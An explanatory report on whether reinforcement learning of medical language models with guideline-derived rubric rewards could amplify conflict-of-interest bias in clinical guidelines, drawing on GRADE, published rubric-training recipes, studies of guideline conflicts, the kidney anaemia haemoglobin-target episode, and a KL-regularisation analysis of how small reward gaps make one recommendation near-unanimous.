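# Does Training AI on Guideline-Based Rubrics Amplify Bias in Medical Guidelines?

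## What is a guideline-derived rubric reward?

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations for care, written by a panel of experts, usually for a medical society or public body. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as statements with recommendations "intended to optimize patient care" based on a systematic review of the evidence. Doctors consult them when choosing a treatment, and hospitals and insurers use them to judge the quality of care. More recently, developers have used them to train medical language models. A guideline condenses a large research literature into fairly short instructions. A developer can turn those instructions into a checklist, have a model answer medical questions, and reward answers that meet more of the checklist's items.

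Some guideline recommendations are conflicted, meaning that their authors or sponsor stand to gain from them, for instance because panel members receive payments from a drug's manufacturer. A conflicted recommendation may still be correct. A tilted recommendation is one that favours an option more than the evidence warrants. Doctors vary, and many deviate from guidelines for good or bad reasons, which limits the effect of a tilted recommendation among clinicians. A model trained to satisfy a checklist may vary much less. The question is whether such training makes tilted recommendations more uniform and more authoritative than they are among clinicians, and whether other criteria could dampen the effect. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on conflicted criteria and measured the result, so the case has to rest on theory and indirect evidence. The training method itself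 is better documented, and several groups have published theirs in detail.

### Strength of recommendation and certainty of evidence

Many panels grade their recommendations with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that an international working group has been developing since 2000. The panel rates the certainty of evidence, meaning its confidence in the estimated effects of a treatment, as high, moderate, low or very low. It separately rates the strength of the recommendation, meaning how firmly it advises the action, as strong or weak (also called conditional). Under the current rules, set out in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a panel recommends an option strongly when its desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditionally when the balance is less clear.

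The two ratings tend to match, since panels should generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. But they can differ, and the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) treats their separation as the defining feature of the system. In one of its examples, randomised trials show with high certainty that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy prolongs life by a few months on average for patients with inoperable lung cancer. Chemotherapy also brings harm and burden, so a panel may recommend the combination only weakly because fully informed patients will make different choices. In the opposite case, only low-quality evidence supports giving plasma or vitamin K to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who has a bleed inside the skull, yet a strong recommendation may be justified because the patient's life is at stake.

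A weak recommendation is meant to leave room for disagreement. According to the handbook, most people in the situation would want the suggested course of action, but many would not, and the clinician should help each patient reach a decision that fits the patient's own values. Two doctors who treat similar patients differently may therefore both be applying the same weak recommendation correctly. Schünemann and colleagues write that adherence to a strong recommendation can serve as an indicator of quality of care, but that for a weak recommendation the indicator should check whether adequate deliberation about the options took place. They add that nobody, including courts and insurers, should view even strong recommendations as dictates. The Institute of Medicine likewise rejects treating guidelines as one-size-fits-all prescriptions.

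### How a rubric becomes a reward

A language model samples its text, so it can give different answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by scoring several answers and making the higher-scoring kinds more likely. In mathematics, the scoring can be a simple comparison with the known solution. Medical questions often have no single correct text to compare with, so developers have turned to rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer to a given question, and a rubric reward is the answer's score on those criteria, which training tries to raise.

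Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, published a complete recipe from the data company Scale AI. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and sampled 16 answers to each question. A second language model, the judge, then rated the answers. In the version with explicit weights, the judge decides for each criterion separately whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer has earned:

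$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the question, *ŷ* the answer, *k* the number of criteria and *w* the weight of each one. The value of *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. The weight is 1.0 for an Essential criterion, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Pitfall criteria in this scheme are phrased positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

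The update uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its usual form, divides the difference by the spread of rewards within the group. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The cycle then repeats with new questions and newly sampled answers. Gunjal and colleagues ran it for 300 steps.

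They also tried a looser version, where the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, its relative gain over training with a judge that had no rubric reached 31%. It is less transparent, though, because nobody can tell how much a particular criterion contributes to the reward.

### From guideline to criterion

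The most direct way to get a criterion is to have a physician write it. 262 physicians from 26 specialties wrote the criteria in HealthBench, according to Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. OpenAI released HealthBench as a test, but its criteria can also serve as rewards, and Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its questions. A physician who writes "recommends drug A" may be thinking of a guideline, a trial or personal habit, and readers can't tell which from the criterion alone.

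Hiring physicians to write criteria is expensive, so for the larger datasets a language model extracts them from a reference answer. For 20,166 medical questions, Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with an ideal answer and asked for 7 to 20 self-contained criteria. Such a rubric reflects guideline content only to the extent that the reference answer does. On a held-out part of HealthBench, the model scored 35.9% after training on rubrics that a language model wrote with access to the reference answer, 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer, and 34.8% with the physicians' own rubrics. A good reference answer evidently supplies information that the rubric-writing model lacks, and a biased one would pass its bias into the rubric in the same way.

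In one of their published examples, a cautious suggestion becomes a requirement in the rubric. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then describes about 150 as "a prudent approach" in line with safe guidelines. The rubric turns this into an Essential criterion, worth 5 points, that the response "must state a clear recommendation" of about 150. Another criterion, worth 4 points, rewards explaining why the first dose should be partial. The rubric therefore keeps the clinical caution but drops the suggestion that 150 is one sensible figure among others. One example cannot show how often this happens, but the required format makes it easy. The prompt allows exactly three fields per criterion (a title, a one-sentence description and a weight). A rubric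 writer could put the strength of a recommendation into the description, but the prompt has no instruction to do so.

A developer can also compile the guideline into a program. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract individual recommendations from American guidelines, along with the target population, the condition, the action, any exceptions and, when available, the evidence grade. It discards candidates that cannot be expressed as a rule linking a condition to an action. It turns each remaining recommendation into a decision tree and then a short Python function, which takes a patient's details and returns the guideline's output. During the GRPO stage, an answer scores 1 if it matches that output, 0 if it does not, and −1 if its format is invalid. The evidence grade does not affect the reward. In the formula above, this is a rubric with one criterion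 that carries all the weight.

Of these versions, the compiled one handles weak recommendations worst. Advice such as "Discuss both options and let the patient decide" is hard to express as a leaf of a decision tree, so it will probably either be filtered out or be turned into a fixed output. Even *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026), which gives credit for several valid guideline paths, does so only when the final answer matches a single target.

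### Drug A and drug B

A constructed example makes the loss easier to follow. Suppose that a panel weakly recommends drug A over drug B for a common condition, on evidence of low certainty, and that several panel members have disclosed payments from the maker of drug A. The guideline contains all of this. A developer then derives the following rubric for a patient's question about treatment:

| Criterion | Points |
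|---|---|
| Recommends drug A first | 5 |
| Checks kidney function before suggesting a dose | 5 |
| Names the symptoms that call for urgent care | 4 |
| Explains the main side effects of the suggested drug | 3 |
| Proposes a date for follow-up | 3 |

An answer that recommends drug A and meets every other criterion scores 20 out of 20, a reward of 1.00. An answer that recommends drug B and also meets every other criterion scores 15, a reward of 0.75. The reward gap is the difference in average reward between answers that recommend one option and those that recommend the other, which here is 0.25. With a compiled guideline, where the reward depends only on whether the recommendation matches the guideline, the gap would be 1.

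The figure of 5 points in 20 is realistic. The dosing criterion accounts for 5 of the 22 positive points in the bicarbonate rubric. One Essential criterion carries about 18% of the reward under Gunjal and colleagues' category weights, given the average mix of criteria in their medical dataset.

Suppose the model produces 16 answers that all meet the other criteria, and 10 put drug A first while 6 put drug B first. The average reward is 0.906. The answers with drug A first score 0.094 above the average and those with drug B first score 0.156 below it, so the update makes drug A more likely and drug B less likely. This change comes entirely from the 5 points for putting drug A first, not from any information about patients, and its size over many updates depends on the details of training.

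The criterion "recommends drug A first" leaves out the guideline's word "weakly", the certainty of the evidence and the panel's disclosures. Panels often signal the strength of a recommendation with a single verb. In the *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines*, for example, "we recommend" marks a strong recommendation and "we suggest" a conditional one, a distinction that a paraphrase can lose without anyone noticing. The MedGuideX pipeline records each guideline's disease or drug, publication date, and patients' age group, race and gender, but lists no field for who paid for the guideline or who sat on the panel. Without this information, a criterion from a biased recommendation looks the same as one from a sound recommendation.

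A hedged answer such as "drug A is a reasonable first choice, though the evidence is thin and many patients prefer drug B" would probably pass and earn the full 1.00, the same as a flat instruction to take drug A. But an answer that presents both drugs evenly and helps the patient choose would probably fail the criterion and earn 0.75, even though GRADE advises clinicians to do something close to this when a recommendation is weak. A rubric criterion is in effect a performance indicator for a model. The one in the table tests adherence to the recommendation, but by the handbook's standard it should test whether the answer weighs the options.

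### Three things that "scale" can mean

Worries about rubric training are often about bias "at scale", and "scale" can refer to several quantities. One is coverage, the number of questions that a single judgement governs. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, shows how large coverage can get. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria for 7,034 medical questions, and physicians revised them until two reviewers agreed. The team then condensed recurring patterns into 119 reusable principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write rubrics for 16,872 further questions without a physician writing any of them. Each question drew on an average of 22.9 principles, so the average principle applied to roughly 3,200 questions.

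This reuse did not lower the score on the main test. A small model's score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9% after training on 7,034 questions with the physician-edited rubrics, and to 24.4% after training on the same questions with rubrics built from the principles. Developers thus have a good reason to apply a few judgements to many answers.

ClinAlign provides evidence about leverage but not about biased drug choices, because its principles concern urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. One discourages overconfidence by requiring a model that cannot examine the patient to state its limits and avoid a definitive diagnosis. The project also shows how disagreement among clinicians can be lost before training starts. Three physicians compared two candidate answers to each question and agreed unanimously in 55.2% of cases. A majority vote settled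 the rest, so the preference labels for nearly half of the dataset don't record the dissenting physician's view. Compiled guidelines have high coverage because one function can generate many training questions from a single recommendation by varying the patient's details.

Scale can also mean strength of optimisation: how many updates the training makes, how large they are, and how far it lets the model move from the base model (the model before this training). Lyu and colleagues typically saw performance level off within 20 steps, whereas the Scale AI team ran 300. Coverage and optimisation can vary independently, so a criterion that applies to thousands of questions may change the model's answers little if training stops early, while a criterion for one question may determine the model's answer to it if training continues for long enough. Amplification in the strict sense depends on optimisation,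 which can make a recommendation more frequent in the trained model than in the base model.

A habit of recommending drug A also affects more people when a model has it than when a doctor does, because the model advises everyone who asks it and the doctor advises only their own patients. This is true even of a base model that has a mild preference for drug A and has had no reinforcement learning. The preference has larger consequences because it reaches more people, not because it has changed.

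### What developers have disclosed

Much of the research is open. Gunjal and colleagues released their dataset and printed their prompts, weights and training settings. Other groups have already built on this work. Ahmadi and colleagues, for example, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the dataset's heart-related questions. A criterion in a public dataset can therefore be used to train models that its authors never see. Lyu and colleagues describe their procedure in similar detail and have promised to release their data once their paper is accepted. They also cite the technical report on Kimi K2, a general-purpose model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as an example of training with rubric rewards, so the method is also used beyond small research models.

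None of these publications documents the rewards used to train the most popular commercial assistants to answer medical questions. Outsiders cannot tell from them which guidelines, if any, those rewards are based on, how much weight a treatment recommendation receives, or whether anyone checks a guideline panel's disclosures before turning its advice into criteria. OpenAI grades its models against physicians' criteria in HealthBench, but that does not show whether it also trains on those criteria.

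## Are guidelines biased by conflicts of interest, and do clinicians correct for it?

Members of guideline panels often disclose payments from drug companies. How much this matters for AI training criteria based on their advice depends on whether the payments bias recommendations, and on whether doctors correct that bias when they depart from guidelines. If conflicted panels gave the same advice as independent ones, a model that followed them uniformly would add no commercial bias. And if doctors depart from biased and sound recommendations equally often, their departures protect patients less than they seem to. The evidence on both points comes from studies of guidelines and doctors, so it is only indirect evidence about AI training.

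### How common conflicts are

Financial ties are widespread among the people who write guidelines. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 studies. Several gave an overall share of guideline authors with ties, which was 35% across various clinical topics, 56% in breast cancer and 77% in neurology. An older survey covered 44 guidelines from the 1990s on common adult diseases. It found that 87% of authors acknowledged some interaction with drug companies, and 59% had relationships with companies whose products their own guideline considered. Forty-two of the guidelines had disclosed nothing.

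Disclosure statements can miss most conflicts of interest. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and identified conflicts for 135 of 254 authors (53%), although only one guideline contained a disclosure statement. All but two of the guidelines had at least one author with a conflict.

Many of the societies that publish guidelines also take industry money. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Campsall, Colizza et al., 2016) examined 95 national and international organisations and the 290 guidelines they had posted to an American clearinghouse in 2012. Of the organisations, 63% received funds from drug or device companies, but only 4 of the 290 guidelines (1%) disclosed a financial relationship between the organisation and such a company. About half the guidelines had a statement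 on committee members' finances.

Most of the organisations had a policy on conflicts of interest, but having one did not guarantee an independent panel. Forty-one organisations told Campsall and colleagues that they required most committee members to be free of conflicts. During the study period, 25 of them published at least one guideline whose disclosures showed that most committee members had conflicts.

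Panel members rarely think industry money affects them. In a survey that Norris and colleagues cite, 7% of guideline authors believed their industry relationships influenced their own conclusions, while 19% believed such relationships influenced their colleagues' recommendations. Shaul Massry, who chaired an American panel on bone disease in kidney patients, told the Los Angeles Times in *Strengthening Bones, Raising Questions* that corporate ties had influenced none of its members: "I told everyone to be objective and fair." He may well have been right about his panel, but neither his assurance nor the survey can establish whether the advice was biased, which requires comparing recommendations.

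### Do conflicted panels recommend more?

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines. Guidelines with financial conflicts of interest were 26% more likely to favour the drug or device in question (relative risk 1.26), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.69 includes no effect and even a slight effect in the opposite direction. At the central estimate, about 53 of every 100 guidelines with conflicts would be favourable, compared with 42 of every 100 without.

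When Nejstgaard and colleagues added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the relative risk was again 1.26, but the estimate was more precise (interval 1.09 to 1.44). They decided on this combined analysis only after seeing the separate results, which weakens it somewhat. The most data come from individual votes on advisory committees, such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve a drug. Across 17,816 votes, members with financial conflicts were 14% more likely to vote for approval (interval 7% to 21%).

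These figures make a modest association likely, but they do not show that conflicts cause favourable recommendations. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of their 21 studies dealt inadequately with confounding. Some studies compared guidelines on different drugs or different groups of patients. An effective new drug may earn favourable recommendations on its merits while its maker, which has money to spend, hires many of the experts in the field. A company may also seek out experts who already like its product. In both cases, conflicts and favourable advice would go together even if no payment had changed anyone's mind. Two of the studies removed part of this problem by each comparing a single pair of guidelines on the same treatment. Both times only the conflicted guideline favoured the treatment, but two pairs are too few to settle the question.

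The estimate may also be too low. Eleven of the 21 studies relied entirely on disclosures in the documents, so they will have counted some conflicted authors as independent. Industry money can also influence a guideline through the research it cites. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite an earlier review in which industry-funded studies, mainly trials, reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others. Even a panel with no conflicts would inherit that bias, so comparing conflicted and independent panels would not detect it.

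Campsall and colleagues asked organisations which of 18 recommended safeguards against conflicts of interest they used, such as barring members with conflicts from votes. Each additional safeguard was associated with 9% fewer positive recommendations about patented products and 32% more negative ones. This is consistent with safeguards reducing a bias towards products, but organisations with strict rules may also be more sceptical in general, and the safeguards were self-reported.

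Even proof that conflicts of interest change panels' recommendations would not show which panels were right. The relative risk compares conflicted panels with independent ones, and independent panels can be too cautious. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, advise clinicians to check for conflicts but concede that the extent to which these influence recommendations "remains uncertain". Judging whether a particular recommendation is biased requires a separate standard, ideally good trials of the treatment.

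### Two studies of diabetes guidelines

Type 2 diabetes is a good place to look for an effect, because many patented drugs compete for the same patients. *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2013) examined 13 guidelines on drugs that lower blood sugar. The share of authors with a financial interest ranged from zero in three guidelines to 94% in the American Diabetes Association's. On average, 30% of authors had an interest in a company that made a patented drug their guideline recommended. Two of the researchers recorded every drug each guideline recommended, without knowing which organisation had written it or what its authors had disclosed. The team then tested whether authors' ties to a manufacturer predicted a recommendation for its drug.

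Neither the panel members' conflicts of interest nor the chair's were significantly associated with the drugs recommended. American guidelines had about five times the odds of recommending a given drug, and larger panels recommended fewer drugs.

This result is evidence against a strong, simple effect of payments, but the test could easily have missed a subtler one. Norris and colleagues counted a drug as recommended if the guideline considered it suitable for any group of patients, even with significant restrictions. If a panel had moved a sponsor's drug from third choice to first, the count would not have changed. That order matters for a rubric because, in the earlier example, the contested 5 points depend on whether drug A comes first. The sample was also small, with only thirteen guidelines, and the clearinghouse that supplied them excluded any that industry had funded directly.

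*Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* (Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) examined the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline. Only 15 of the guideline's 25 authors were American physicians, whose industry payments are listed in a federal database. Of those 15, 12 had received industry money in the previous three years, and the median among those paid was about $18,000. Their declarations mostly matched the database, though one author had not declared a research payment of more than $10,000.

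The guideline contained 471 recommendations, and 93% of them encouraged a treatment, test or other intervention. About a third rested on low-quality evidence or expert opinion. Recommendations with weaker support encouraged an intervention more often (odds ratio 1.56, interval 0.96 to 2.56), although chance could explain the difference. Without an unconflicted guideline for comparison, none of this can be attributed to payments. Experts may write more often about what to do than about what to avoid. Still, a developer who extracted criteria from this guideline would get a long list of things to recommend, many of them backed by weak evidence.

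### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

In the treatment of anaemia, later trials did supply a separate standard. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Since the 1980s, doctors have been able to replace it with drugs called erythropoiesis-stimulating agents. They adjust the dose to reach a target level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, so a higher target generally means more of the drug. Healthy adults have at least 12 or 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood (g/dL). *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Teehan and Benz, 2011) recounts that early studies found patients had more energy and a better quality of life, and that use of the drugs spread before randomised trials had established which haemoglobin level was best for the heart.

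An early warning came from a trial sponsored by Amgen, which makes the drugs Epogen and Aranesp. The trial aimed for a hemoglobin level of 14 g/dL in one group of patients and a lower level in the other. Its reviewers suspended it in 1996. By then, 183 of 618 patients in the high group had died, compared with 150 of 615 in the low group, according to the newspaper report *As kidney drug doses rise, so do warnings*. The 1998 journal article on the trial described the excess deaths as statistically insignificant, so a panel could still regard it as an open question whether the higher target was harmful.

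The National Kidney Foundation, an American charity, publishes influential guidelines on kidney disease. Its 2000 guideline set a hemoglobin target of 11 to 12 g/dL, and a 2006 update raised the upper limit to 13, according to *Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia*. The panel did not wait for the final results of trials testing higher targets. The new range encouraged more aggressive treatment than the FDA recommended. In *Treatment of Anemia Questioned*, a 2006 news report, the kidney specialist Daniel Coyne said, "The guidelines are funded through the National Kidney Foundation by industry, by and large."

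Amgen's two anemia drugs brought in $6.6 billion in 2006, and Johnson & Johnson's Procrit brought in another $3.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kidney guidelines could hurt anemia drug sales* (2007).

Results then came out from three large trials of patients with kidney disease who were not on dialysis. The summary below follows Teehan and Benz.

| Trial | Patients | Haemoglobin targets (g/dL) | Result, higher target against lower |
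|---|---|---|---|
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 | 13.5 or 11.3 | 125 against 97 patients died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure (hazard ratio 1.34, interval 1.03 to 1.74) |
| CREATE (2006) | 603 | 13–15 or 10.5–11.5 | 58 against 47 cardiovascular events, not a significant difference |
| TREAT (2009) | 4,038, all with diabetes | About 13, or the drug only below 9 | 5.0% against 2.6% had a stroke; no significant difference in the combined rate of death and cardiovascular events |

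The higher targets had some benefits. Patients with the higher target reported better general health and physical function in CREATE, and fewer of them needed a transfusion in TREAT (14.8%, compared with 24.5% in the other group). But none of the trials showed the cardiovascular benefit that would have justified aiming for normal haemoglobin, and two found serious harm.

In April 2007, after the first two trials, the foundation's panel returned to a target of 11 to 12. Eckardt (2007), who co-chaired the panel, said the revision was based on a new systematic review that included five recent trials. Another member, Berns (2007), called in a talk that year for an end to industry influence on guideline development and for less "one size fits all" treatment of anaemia.

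Judged by these results, the upper limit of 13 was biased towards treatment. The trials do not show that the whole 2006 range was wrong, since they tested targets of 13 and above and most of the range was lower. They also do not show why the panel raised the limit. The panel may have given great weight to quality of life, or assumed, as was common and reasonable, that a normal level is a healthy one. The error was in the sponsors' interest, which is suspicious but does not prove that they influenced the panel.

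Later guidelines complicate a purely financial explanation. Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international guideline body, listed Amgen and many other drug companies among its sponsors in KDIGO (2012). Yet its hemoglobin target, which *Physical health-related quality of life at higher achieved hemoglobin levels* reports as 10 to 11.5 g/dL, was lower than the American target had ever been. By then, three trials had made a higher target hard to justify. The successor guideline, KDIGO (2026), recommends staying below 11.5 g/dL, according to the summary by Guideline Central (2026). Sponsorship may influence guidelines most when evidence is limited, as it was in 2006.

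In the summer of 2006, a rubric criterion such as "aims for haemoglobin of 11 to 13" would have looked reasonable, and a developer who checked it against the published guideline would have found that it matched.

### How often doctors depart from guidelines

Doctors follow guidelines far less consistently than such a criterion would demand. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) examined 12,880 decisions that 61 Dutch family doctors recorded, covered by 47 recommendations. The doctors followed the recommendations 61% of the time. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) compared patients' records with 439 indicators of good care and found that adults received about 55% of the care the indicators called for. Both studies are old and rates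 vary widely between conditions, so the figures are a rough guide to current practice.

*Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 76 studies of what keeps doctors from following guidelines. Some doctors had never heard of the guideline or did not know its content. Others disagreed with it, doubted that it would help, or found it hard to change a habit. Patients' wishes could conflict with the recommendation, and doctors also cited lack of time and inadequate reimbursement. A patient's other illnesses can also be a good reason not to follow a guideline, since Lima and colleagues tell clinicians to check how closely their patient matches the people a recommendation was written for.

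Only some of these reasons involve judging whether the recommendation is right. For example, a doctor who has never read a guideline is as likely to depart from its good advice as from its bad advice.

Doctors who use GRADE's ratings as intended will follow strong recommendations more often than weak ones. Grol and colleagues' study predates GRADE but makes a related comparison. The Dutch doctors followed recommendations based on research evidence in 71% of decisions and other recommendations in 57%. The gap was wider between uncontroversial recommendations, which they followed 68% of the time, and controversial ones, which they followed 35% of the time. Doctors evidently do treat weaker recommendations differently, at least when they can see the weakness.

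A biased panel can make weak evidence harder to see, though, by labeling a recommendation strong when the evidence supports only a weak one. The doctor then loses the signal that would have prompted a discussion with the patient. Lima and colleagues advise clinicians that a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence is generally a warning sign, but a busy doctor who reads only the recommendation will not notice the mismatch.

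### When do departures correct a bias?

In the drug A and drug B example, suppose a fair reading of the evidence would put 50 of 100 patients on each drug, but a biased guideline recommends drug A for all of them. Doctors follow the guideline for 60 patients, close to the Dutch average, and use their own judgment for the other 40. If they divide those 40 evenly, 80 patients receive drug A, which is still 30 too many. Even if all 40 received drug B, 60 patients would be on drug A, 10 too many.

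Doctors who depart from every guideline at the same rate therefore reduce the effect of biased and sound recommendations equally, which does not correct the bias. To correct it, they would have to depart more often where the advice is biased. The Dutch figures suggest that this happens to some extent, since bias is probably more common where evidence is thin or experts disagree. But doctors cannot respond to a conflict they do not know about, and Campsall and colleagues found that 1% of guidelines disclosed the organisation's own funding, so doctors usually would not know.

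The calculation also assumes that doctors who make up their own minds are impartial, but many of them hear from the same companies as the panel. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) linked records of company-sponsored meals to the prescriptions of about 280,000 American physicians. The meals cost less than $20 on average. Physicians who had received a single meal promoting the brand-name cholesterol drug rosuvastatin had 18% higher odds of prescribing it over alternatives in its class. For the brand-name blood-pressure drug nebivolol, the odds were 70% higher.

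Sales representatives may visit doctors who already like their product, so existing preferences probably explain part of this association. Still, the association is very consistent. *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies. In 30 of them, payments were associated with more prescribing of the payer's drugs in every analysis, and the other six had mixed results.

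If marketing persuades the independent-minded doctors in the example to give drug A to 30 of their 40 patients, the total rises to 90. Doctors can even go further than the guideline recommends. In anaemia treatment, according to GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, the average haemoglobin of American dialysis patients rose from 10 g/dL in 1993 to 12 in 2004. The American target at the time was 11 to 12. With the average at the top of that range, a large share of patients must have been above it. Some overshoot is unavoidable, because haemoglobin fluctuates and a doctor trying to keep a patient above 11 will sometimes exceed 12.

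Higher doses were also profitable. GeriPal notes that DaVita, a large dialysis company, earned a quarter of its 2005 dialysis revenue from these drugs and had an agreement with Amgen that included rebates. A Washington Post investigation, summarised in MDedge's *Washington Post Blasts Proliferation of ESAs for Anemia*, found that manufacturers had lobbied for a payment system that rewarded physicians for giving large doses. The guideline favoured higher doses too, but a doctor who ignored it still faced the manufacturers' influence and the clinic's financial incentives.

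Average haemoglobin kept rising for eight years after reviewers suspended the 1996 trial, and the foundation lowered its target only after the results of new trials came out, though many individual doctors were surely more cautious.

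## How can training turn a common recommendation into a near-unanimous one?

Some variety in treatment remains because some doctors depart from guidelines, and a base model's answers vary too. Suppose that, when asked the question from the drug A example, the base model puts drug A first in 60% of its answers and drug B first in 40%. In theory, training can raise the 60% to 95% or more, even though the rubric gives only 0.25 more for putting drug A first, a quarter of the total reward. The derivation that follows describes an idealised training run. Applying it to guidelines is an inference, and the experiments that support the derivation concern other subjects.

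### The trade between reward and staying close

Developers often combine the reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength. Raising β keeps the trained model closer to the base model and gives the reward less influence.

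Consider only the choice between the two drugs. Let *p* be the share of the base model's answers that put drug A first, *q* the share after training, and *d* the reward gap. The ideal *q* maximises

$$q\,d \;-\; \beta\left[\,q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\,\right]$$

Here *qd* is the extra reward that the model earns by recommending drug A, and the bracket is the KL divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

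$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of drug A by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. For complete answers, the ideal model likewise multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other distribution does as well. The two-option formula is exact if answers do equally well on the other criteria whichever drug they recommend.

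With a base share of 60% (odds of 1.5) and a gap of 0.25, the formula gives the results below. Decision entropy measures how evenly the model splits its choices between the two options, from 0 bits if it always chooses the same one to 1 bit for an even split.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share recommending drug A | Decision entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 71% | 0.87 |
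| 0.1 | 12.2 | 94.8% | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 148 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

At β = 0.1, moving from 60% to 94.8% raises the average reward by 0.087 and the penalty by 0.033. Continuing to 100% would add 0.013 in reward but 0.018 in penalty, so the ideal model stays below 100%. Halving β squares the multiplier. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) summarises the pattern as linear differences in reward becoming exponential differences in probability.

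Training can also make a minority recommendation dominant. If the base model puts drug A first in only 30% of its answers, training at β = 0.1 raises that share to 84%. At that β, any option with a base share above about 8% becomes the majority answer if its reward is 0.25 higher.

A compiled guideline has a stronger effect because its reward gap is 1, which raises drug A's share to 92% even at β = 0.5 and above 99.99% at β = 0.1. The wording of the answers may still vary. Dymetman shows that for rewards of 0 or 1, as β approaches zero, the ideal model approaches the base model restricted to answers that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Such a model could explain drug A in many ways and never recommend drug B. Dymetman also argues that a real model, which can only approximate this ideal, tends to concentrate on a few passing answers, which would make the wording uniform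 too.

### How strong the penalty is in practice

Published training runs often use a β lower than any in the table. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a study of ways to combine rubric criteria, used 0.04. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), which trained models to answer biomedical questions, used 0.001. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which trained health models with rubric rewards, used 0.0001. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on HealthBench's rubrics with no effective KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds in the drug A example by a number with 109 digits. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a penalty this low to effectively leave a single solution.

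These coefficients are not directly comparable with those in the table, partly because GRPO usually rescales the reward before the penalty is applied. Health-SCORE also adjusts its coefficient during training to keep the divergence near a target of 0.001. This target may be looser than it looks, because common training software averages the divergence over tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. If the target works that way here, the divergence over a 500-token answer can total about 0.5. Moving the choice of drug from 60% to 100% adds 0.51, though other changes during training would also count toward the total.

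*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the concentration on one answer to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty opposes this concentration rather than causing it. Without any penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however small its lead.

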